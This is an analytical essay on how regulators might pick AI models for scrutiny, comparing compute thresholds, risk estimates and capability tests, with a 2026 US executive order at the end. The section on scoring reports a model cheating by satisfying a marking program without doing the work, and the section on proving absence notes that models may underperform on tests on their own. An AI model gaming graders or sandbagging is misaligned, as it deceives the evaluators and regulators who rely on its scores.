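The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that several changes came within the same few months, including more computation when models are used, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. On that measure,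 models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training them for.

A regulator who relied on training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 performed better. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower compute partly to competition. OpenAI did not have time to gather the data and run the experiments needed to post-train a very large model on a comparable scale. This suggests that the lower figure reflects the circumstances of one year, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute.

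### Training on other models' outputs

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on text generated by a stronger one. The new model's training compute total does not include the compute used to train the stronger model, although the new model benefits from it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. According to the article, they follow through distillation, techniques that American companies have already proved, cheaper versions of those companies' training tasks, leaked ideas and theft. Dwarkesh gives more weight to data, which followers can collect by querying a public service. He reasons that followers would take longer to catch up if the leaders' advantage lay in training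 tricks, which nobody can copy that way.

Which of them is right matters little to the filter, because either way a company may build a model close to the frontier with much less training compute than the leaders used. The recital's reference to synthetic data helps when a company generates the data itself, because the company can count those operations. A company that buys answers from someone else's model has no such count and can't be expected to know how much compute went into training that model.

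### Better algorithms

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Current estimates of the yearly reduction include about threefold and about sixfold, and some are higher.

Epoch AI estimates the effect by combining the trend in its capabilities index with data on how much compute went into each model, then statistically separating the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. The data is the weak point, because developers usually keep their compute totals secret and the analyst has to estimate them for many recent models. The method also measures general capability on benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for general capability.

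To see how these rates affect a threshold, suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the capability will need 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. If it falls sixfold a year, the capability will need 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The tenfold rate in the table shows the effect of a higher estimate.

| Yearly saving | After one year | After two years | After three years |
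|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The training compute needed for a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP falls to the EU's threshold in a little over two years at the lowest rate, and in about 15 months at the middle rate.

Heim and Koessler treat such reductions in training compute as ordinary progress, not evasion of the rules, which seems fair to the developers. But a model that falls below a threshold because of ordinary research goes unexamined, just like one a company deliberately kept small. Calling the reductions "gradual" is also not very reassuring, because lawmaking is slow too. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and a threefold annual reduction compounds to 27-fold in three years.

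One remedy is to measure effective compute, which is the number of physical operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year would count as 9 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. The regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, which is among the things developers guard most closely.

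### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. These included some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and some used considerably less compute than that. He said that people outside the company had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

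He concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. According to IT之家, he also said that relying on that threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the regulations, but the article does not specify which models or rule he meant. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, a proposal that others dispute.

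McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not publish an accounting method, and no outside body has checked the claim. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion, notes a clarification on X that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Another participant points out that the claim could still be true if Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26, and guesses that they did.

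Defensible choices about what to count could together change a model's reported training compute several-fold. Suppose Anthropic trains a finished model further on new data and releases the result under a new name. It could report the compute from both stages or only the later one, and it could include or leave out the compute used to generate training data with a larger Claude.

The claim fits what Anthropic had disclosed before, though it presents the company as more efficient than its rivals, which may be a further reason for caution. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison relayed a note from the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. McCandlish also drew a conclusion that is unfavorable to Anthropic. He expects a lower threshold to affect his company more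 than most others, because more of its models would come within the rules.

If the claim is roughly right, it is a strong argument against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but a much weaker one against using compute as a metric. A frontier model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below that threshold but would be at four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. We can't tell from the disclosure how many Claude models, if any, are below 10^25, because "considerably less" might mean a half or a twentieth of 10^26.

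### How many models a threshold would catch

The obvious response is to lower the threshold, but then more models come within it, and someone has to examine them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. These are their forecasts for the end of 2028, as running totals of all models released by then:

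| Threshold | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These numbers come from a three-step calculation. The first step is to project how much computation the world will use for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold each year in the middle estimate. The second is to assume that 40 percent of that computation goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. The third is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the largest one accounted for about 90 percent of all training compute.

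The number of models that cross the threshold in this calculation depends heavily on the size of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning let vary between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training compute. A run that takes half of the total leaves less compute for others, so fewer models cross the threshold. If the largest run takes only a twentieth, enough compute is left for many companies to do runs of a similar size.

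The forecast includes some models that the AI Act would not cover, because they will never reach the European market. It leaves out modified versions of covered models, although a company that makes one may itself acquire duties. It also omits obscure models, because its data come from a list of notable ones.

McCandlish's statement also casts doubt on Kumar and Manning's forecast, which extrapolates from a period when developers improved models mainly through larger training runs. If developers can now reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, fewer models may cross that threshold than the forecast predicted. A regulator might take the shorter list as good news, even though it would omit some of the most capable models.

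### A threshold that moves with the largest run

A rule could instead cover every model whose training took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning find that this would keep the workload steady. Their middle forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, whereas each fixed threshold catches more new models each year.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would appeal to a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but a model can stop being covered without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. If someone then completes a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and released the following year is not covered, even though better algorithms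 may have made it more capable than the first.

A moving threshold also makes each company's duties depend on what its competitors do. A developer planning a training run would have to know the size of the largest one, which its owner may want to keep secret. A single unusually large run would also raise the threshold for everyone. The regulator could address the secrecy problem by publishing a new threshold once a year without naming the run behind it.

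### Reasons to lower or raise a fixed threshold

Most existing rules use a number that stays fixed unless officials change it. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold, and Heim and Koessler think the right direction is not obvious.

The main reason to lower a training compute threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP misses increasingly capable models. Heavier use of post-training has the same effect if a rule counts only compute from the initial training run. A government might also lower the threshold because more people are trying to misuse AI, or because it has learned that its hospitals or power grid are easier to attack than it thought.

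If regulators examine dozens of models just above the threshold and find them harmless, they have reason to raise it, so that they can use their time on stronger models. Society may also learn to cope with an ability that was alarming when it was new, for example by repairing the software flaws that a model could exploit, which would be another reason to raise the threshold.

Cost is another reason to raise the threshold over time. A training run of 10^26 operations costs an estimated $70 million, so a run of 10^25 would cost about $7 million at the same prices. If the price of computation halved every two years, the smaller run would cost less than $2 million after four years, and universities and small firms would begin to cross a threshold meant for the richest companies. Raising the threshold would spare them, but it would also exempt their models, which would be more capable than any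 that $2 million could have bought before.

The direction in which a compute threshold should move depends on its aim. To keep covering models of the same capability, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year. To keep covering only models close to the frontier, it would have to rise over the same period to 1.6 × 10^26, 144 times the lower figure, if the largest training run grew fourfold a year.

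A regulator who is worried about a specific ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, needs the lower compute threshold, because that ability is no less dangerous once many models have it. The higher threshold suits a regulator who mainly wants to study abilities that nobody has seen before.

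## Why risk estimates come too late and cost too much

Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A regulator could try to avoid both by estimating risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, so a risk estimate might be that a model will raise the yearly chance of a billion-euro cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points. A test showing that the model can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks measures only capability, because it doesn't cover who will attack whom or how much damage they will do.

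Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at breaking into an old program that many hospitals use. If one company lets only its own security staff use its model and the other publishes its model's parameters, the second model poses far more risk, even though both models get the same test score. If the hospitals then replace the old program, both models become less dangerous without changing.

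*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. Forecasters seem to agree that capabilities and risk can grow at different rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a trial showed a fivefold gain in laboratory skill from language models.

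### From scenarios to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate AI risks. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to hacking.

The work starts with a list of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The researchers discarded unrealistic combinations, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure, and kept nine, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

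They then broke each attack into steps. A criminal group that wants a ransom from a small company might break in through a flaw in its website, move through the network, copy the files and encrypt them. The formula for the expected harm is:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In these risk models, an attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. A five-step attack whose steps each work 80 percent of the time would succeed 33 percent of the time. If an AI model raised each step to 90 percent, the attack would succeed 59 percent of the time. A modest improvement at every step can therefore cause a lot of extra harm.

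To find how much harm AI adds, the researchers first estimated the harm without it, using crime data, case studies and expert review. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test task. For each factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again.

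Finally, a computer drew a value at random from each expert's range for every factor, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

### Why a legal line does not fit inside the range

An invented example shows how wide that spread can be. Suppose experts give these ranges for one kind of attack with a new model:

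| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Damage per success | €10 million | €100 million |

Each range is only tenfold, which is fairly narrow for something nobody has observed. But the results are:

low: 1 × 0.01 × €10 million = €100,000 a year

high: 10 × 0.1 × €100 million = €100 million a year

The high estimate is a thousand times the low one. If a law applied to models with an expected harm above €3 million a year, nobody could tell from these figures whether it covered this model.

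The developer could escape the law without making extreme claims. It could assume 2 attempts, a 2 percent chance of success and €20 million of damage, which gives €0.8 million. A critic who assumed 5 attempts, 5 percent and €50 million would get €12.5 million. Each assumption differs by a factor of only 2.5, but the developer's estimate puts the model well below the threshold and the critic's puts it well above.

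All three factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest values together. If the uncertainties are independent, and each tenfold range is a 90 percent interval with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent interval for the result is about 54-fold. In the example, it would run from roughly €0.4 million to €23 million, still on both sides of the line.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their factors are independent, but that this is rarely justified because abilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for these relationships takes more work, since five factors have 10 pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45.

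Risk estimates can still distinguish a spam filter from a frontier model, because the two ranges of estimated risk wouldn't overlap, but training compute can distinguish them for much less money.

### What risk models have achieved so far

The hacking study is among the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI risk. Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect, and nine accepted. They assessed only one of the study's nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. That scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates and then revise them in a second round. The researchers say this process takes weeks or months.

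For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates by playing five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

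The human estimates also had a long tail of very large losses. The average loss was above the 75th percentile, so a legal threshold based on it would depend heavily on rare disasters, which are the hardest part to estimate.

The best AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The researchers attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' narrower ranges, which left out some of the large losses in the original estimate. An AI model could therefore look safer because an expert gave a narrower range. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage, but think publishing them is useful because it lets experts find out where they disagree.

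An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), invited twenty experts to estimate only one factor, the chance that a cybercrime group would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The baseline without a language model was 25 percent, and the estimates suggested that the models of the time might raise that chance by 5 to 10 percent.

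There are fewer past biological attacks to learn from. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The difference amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

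This is alarming if correct, but it describes a world in which such models exist, while a regulator has to decide about one model at a time. The tenth model with these abilities would probably add much less risk than the first. Koessler and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems that competitors already offer. If it does, two rival developers can each argue that their own model adds almost no risk because the other's is just as dangerous.

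*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score for biological misuse that people can read as expected casualties per incident. It divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment. A casualty figure is easier to understand than a benchmark score, but it can also suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the lack of reliable estimates makes it hard to set risk thresholds for unlikely events with severe consequences.

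None of these estimates has much of a track record. Jackson and colleagues explain that researchers normally check a risk model against past events, but the catastrophes in question haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. The workshop participants hoped that combining many weak sources of evidence would at least give the right order of magnitude. They also worried about missing scenarios, which would make many current estimates lower bounds, so a model with a low estimate may still be dangerous in a way nobody considered.

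The cost of estimating risk is easier to defend when it is spread over many models. Once experts have linked test scores to risk, an evaluator can put a new model's scores into the same calculation without consulting the experts again. One calculation could serve thousands of models, although someone would have to update it as attackers and defenders changed their methods.

But this solution delays the estimate, because there are no test scores until the developer has at least partly trained the model. The estimate also loses much of its advantage over a capability test, because it adds little to the test scores. The hacking study assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, so two models with the same scores get the same risk estimate, even if one has excellent safeguards.

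A risk estimate made while a company is still planning a model would arrive in time, but experts would have to guess the model's capabilities. Their best evidence might well be the planned training compute.

### Using risk thresholds after selection

The case for using risk directly is still strong in principle, because the law's purpose is to prevent harm. Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and a risk estimate is the only one of the four metrics that directly addresses such a definition. The other three can lead a regulator to spend time on a model that is large, capable or popular but harmless.

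Koessler and colleagues also describe several practical advantages of limiting risk directly. A limit stated in deaths or money lets a regulator treat hacking and biological weapons consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one area than in the other. A company that accepts a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is tolerable. A regulator that limits risk can also leave the company to find the cheapest safeguards.

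Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. UK nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But engineers in these industries can specify most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose model.

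Even with a perfect estimate, deciding how much risk to accept would be a political choice. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly likelihoods that range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Developers would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have a different outside assessor estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the answers to reach a convenient total, but this adds work.

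Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a different use for each kind of threshold. Compute thresholds identify the models that need a closer look and perhaps some early precautions. Capability thresholds are the main trigger for further safeguards. Risk thresholds should help set the capability thresholds and may also inform decisions about particular models, but they shouldn't be decisive for either purpose until the risk estimates improve.

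To set a capability threshold this way, a regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use a risk model to find the capability at which an AI model without safeguards would exceed that level of risk. The estimate would still be uncertain, but experts could debate it once, in public, instead of with each developer about each model. Developers would then be judged on a test result, which is much easier to check than a forecast of harm.

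Selecting models first also makes the effort more worthwhile, since months of expert work might be reasonable for 40 models but absurd for 2,000. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two risk models could disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That agreement would help a company choose safeguards for a model already under scrutiny, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide whether to scrutinise the model. The EU's Code of Practice likewise includes risk modelling for providers whose models the law has already classed as posing systemic risk. Those providers are expected to use "state of the art" methods, although researchers haven't agreed on what those are.

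### Could a short questionnaire do the job?

A regulator could send every developer a form instead of seeking detailed estimates. Murray and colleagues describe a simpler method by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses broad bands instead of precise probabilities. It multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. A developer might complete the form in a day or two, at a cost close to the 1,000 euros assumed earlier for a compute check.

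The form would be cheap enough, but it would lose most of the appeal of risk estimates. If each band covered a tenfold range, multiplying three correct answers could still leave a thousandfold range. A developer could lower the result a thousandfold by choosing the next band down for every answer, and the regulator would struggle to prove any single answer wrong.

Language models could fill in the form instead, which would at least stop developers from choosing their own answers. Their estimates can be surprisingly consistent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 percent of models put that risk between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while human experts did not agree this closely. But the typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive, so the result could depend on how much the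 regulator spends. The models may also agree because they were trained on similar data. Jackson and colleagues raise the further problem that the estimates would come from the same kind of system as the ones being assessed.

A more useful form would collect facts, such as whether the developer trained the model on data about viruses, whether anyone will be able to download the parameters, and whether the model can run code or operate laboratory equipment. Inspectors could check many of these answers, and a developer would know some of them before training. The answers wouldn't provide a risk estimate, but they could help inspectors notice a specialised biology model such as ESM3, which falls below the EU's compute threshold.

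## Why capability evaluations are hard to use first

Koessler and colleagues want to use test results to determine which safeguards a company needs. If tests are good enough for that, a regulator could also use them to choose which models to examine. Tests measure what the regulator is worried about more directly than training compute does. A model that hacks well scores high on a test of hacking ability, whether its developer used an enormous training run or a better algorithm.

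Heim and Koessler ruled out capability evaluations as a first filter because regulators could not use them easily or early enough. They limited this judgement to the state of the field in 2024. Since then, the United States has adopted a rule that selects models by testing alone.

### What the tests cost

Capability evaluations fall into three broad kinds. In an automated benchmark, a program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers, so it mainly requires computing power to run the model. In expert probing, specialists in a field such as hacking or virology spend weeks trying to get dangerous help out of the model and judging whether that help would work. The third kind, a trial with human participants, is the only one that directly measures how much the model helps a person. Researchers set everyone the same task, give only some of them the model, and compare the results.

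The figures in this table are invented to show how the costs scale, because real prices are hard to find. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside testers who see a company's non-public information usually work under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public.

| Kind of test | Example | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of short questions | 1,000 questions × 5 attempts × 20,000 tokens, at €10 per million tokens | €1,000 | Hours |
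| Benchmark of long tasks | 200 tasks × 5 attempts × 5 million tokens, at the same price | €50,000 | Days |
| Expert probing in one field | 10 specialists × 6 weeks × €4,000 a week | €240,000 | Weeks |
| Trial with human participants | 150 people × 20 days × €300 a day | €900,000 | Months |

Twenty benchmarks of short questions would cost €20,000, the price assumed earlier for a basic set. Expert probing in two fields would cost €480,000, close to the €500,000 assumed for a full evaluation. Writing the tasks is an additional expense, but it can be spread over every model tested.

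Public testing budgets are small compared with these sums. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If a full evaluation cost half a million dollars, the American centre's entire budget would pay for 20 a year.

### Nothing to test before training

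While a company is planning a model, a regulator can only use a forecast of its capabilities. Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well, but OpenAI did not know beforehand at what loss its models would start to reason or solve open mathematical problems.

Capability evaluations are hard to use first partly because a model's success rate on long tasks can jump suddenly even when its accuracy on each step improves steadily. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish the task about 0.5 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will finish about 8 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 61 percent. A forecaster who looked only at finished tasks would see almost no successes at first, then occasional ones, then success in most attempts.

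Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, rose about this abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. In March, a company planning an autumn release could hardly have predicted the jump from the scores it had. This is an extreme case, though, because designers of new benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail, so scores have a long way to rise.

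A rule based on forecasts would also depend on the developer's honesty. If a company predicted a weak model and trained a strong one, the regulator would have to prove that the prediction had been unreasonable when the company made it. A developer can keep to an estimate of training compute, however, because it controls how much compute it uses and can stop at the amount it declared.

### One model, several scores

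A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs other software, called a harness, which passes it the task, carries out its commands and records what has happened.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A regulator with a threshold of 80 percent would have selected Astra for examination only if it had used the second result.

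The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they are all tested under the same conditions. The higher score is closer to what a skilled customer or criminal could get out of the model. A regulator could make results comparable by writing one harness into the rules. But somebody could publish a better harness a month later, and a model that had already passed would then be able to do more than the test had found.

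*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. That is good practice for a handful of audited companies, but applying it to a first filter would mean repeatedly testing thousands of models. A model's training compute, by contrast, stays the same unless someone trains it further.

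Scores also depend on how attempts are marked. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model might cheat by satisfying the marking program without doing the work. The time horizon is lower when such attempts count as failures than when they count as successes.

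It's unclear which is right. The model might have managed the task honestly if there had been no shortcut, and finding the shortcut can take the kind of skill that worries a regulator concerned about hacking. METR also considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures are above that limit.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, but a factor of 24 would represent only about 18 months of progress if the best models' time horizons doubled every four months. Training compute in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a company that understated its compute by a factor of four would hide a year of progress. Compute is still the better measure to use first, mainly because a regulator can set the counting rules in advance and check the result against a cloud provider's records.

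### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs and automated tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The percentages imply that the benchmark had 500 problems and that at least 82 of them had faulty tests, so a perfect programmer could have scored as little as 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. These opposite errors won't necessarily cancel out, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

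Researchers can replace a bad benchmark more easily than a regulator whose threshold depends on it could. A company whose model scored just above the threshold could challenge the model's selection by pointing to the faulty questions, and correcting each question would change what the threshold meant.

### Results that arrive too late

Human trials avoid some of these problems because they measure whether people can do something dangerous with a model's help. But they are slow. One trial tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. It ran with 153 participants in mid-2025, and the researchers published the results in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models.

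A regulator could wait for a new human trial before approving each model, but that would delay every release by months. It could instead extrapolate from the last trial, but it would need another measure to judge how much better the new model was. Human trials are therefore most useful for learning what a benchmark score means in practice. If a model that scores 60 percent on a biology test doesn't help novices do better, a regulator has some reason not to worry about other models with that score.

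Expert probing is quicker, but even six weeks is longer than some companies will want to leave between finishing a model and selling it.

### Proving that an ability is absent

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model tries to break into a practice network 100 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, a criminal who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times.

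An evaluator would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. At the prices in the table, each attempt at a long task costs €50, so checking this one task would cost €150,000.

Trials with people have the same difficulty. Suppose a model doubles the share of novices who can complete a procedure, from 10 percent to 20 percent. Researchers comparing novices with and without the model would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 75 in each group, they would miss it more often than not.

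All of this assumes that the evaluator has found the best way to use the model. An evaluator with only the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 would not have known that GPT-6 Astra could score almost 100 percent. Developers may also make their models underperform on tests, or models may do so on their own, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes audits that could rule out serious deception by a company as not yet feasible.

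Capability tests are therefore better at adding models to a regulator's list than at removing them. This is also a problem for defenders of compute thresholds, who rely on later tests to clear the harmless models that a compute filter selects.

### What cheap benchmarks can do

Many of these difficulties concern expensive tests or precise scores, and a first filter may need neither. It has to separate frontier models from all others, and a set of automated benchmarks costing €20,000 may be enough for that. Even the lower of Astra's two scores was far above what any model had achieved six months earlier.

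Combining benchmarks makes the result more dependable. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If s is 0.2, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score about 88 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

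Faulty questions distort an index of several benchmarks less than they distort a single benchmark. If one benchmark marks many correct answers wrong, the calculation mostly counts it as a harder benchmark, and the other benchmarks limit the remaining error. An index also sometimes ranks models more sensibly than training compute does, for example by putting o3 above GPT-4.5.

An index does less to correct for differences between harnesses, because a better harness may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once, so the errors don't average out. An index also measures general ability, so the world's best protein-design model could have no meaningful score on one made up mostly of coding, mathematics and reasoning.

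Testing the copies of a model that developers save during training solves part of the timing problem. A regulator could ask developers to run the benchmarks on each copy. Ten rounds at €20,000 each would cost €200,000, or roughly 0.3 percent of the cost of a training run that uses 10^26 operations. The developer would learn about an alarming ability weeks or months before the model was finished, in time to pause the run or improve its safeguards.

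Testing a model during training would give a warning only after the run had started, perhaps too late to build a secure data centre. An unfinished model also does worse than the same model after reinforcement learning, so a regulator would have to set a lower threshold for unfinished models without knowing how much ability later training would add.

A simpler solution to the timing problem is to look at the company's previous model. If it crossed the capability threshold, the regulator can presume that the next one will too and ask for precautions before training begins. This works for established developers, who build most of the strongest models, but not for a newcomer or for a company whose previous model was mediocre and whose next one is trained with ten times the compute.

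Cheap benchmarks, indices and early testing therefore remove most of the cost, much of the error from faulty questions and some of the delay. But results still depend on the harness, a negative result is still weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and there is still no test to apply before a new company's first large training run.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that selects models by capability and sets no compute threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

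Designating models by capability avoids the biggest weakness of the 2023 order, which started at 10^26 operations of training compute. The NSA could still designate a Claude model trained with less compute than that if it were very good at hacking.

Designation makes very little compulsory. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. They can also help choose those partners. The section that sets this up expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

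Developers seem able to refuse testing only before a model is released. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the order gives companies no way to opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though the rest of the scheme is voluntary. That seems right for a released model, which the agency can use like any other customer. But nothing in the order lets the NSA demand access to an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's cooperation before release, when an early warning would be most useful.

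In practice, the first filter is often a company's own decision to come forward. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company like OpenAI, which expects close scrutiny anyway, has reasons to cooperate that an unknown start-up may not have.

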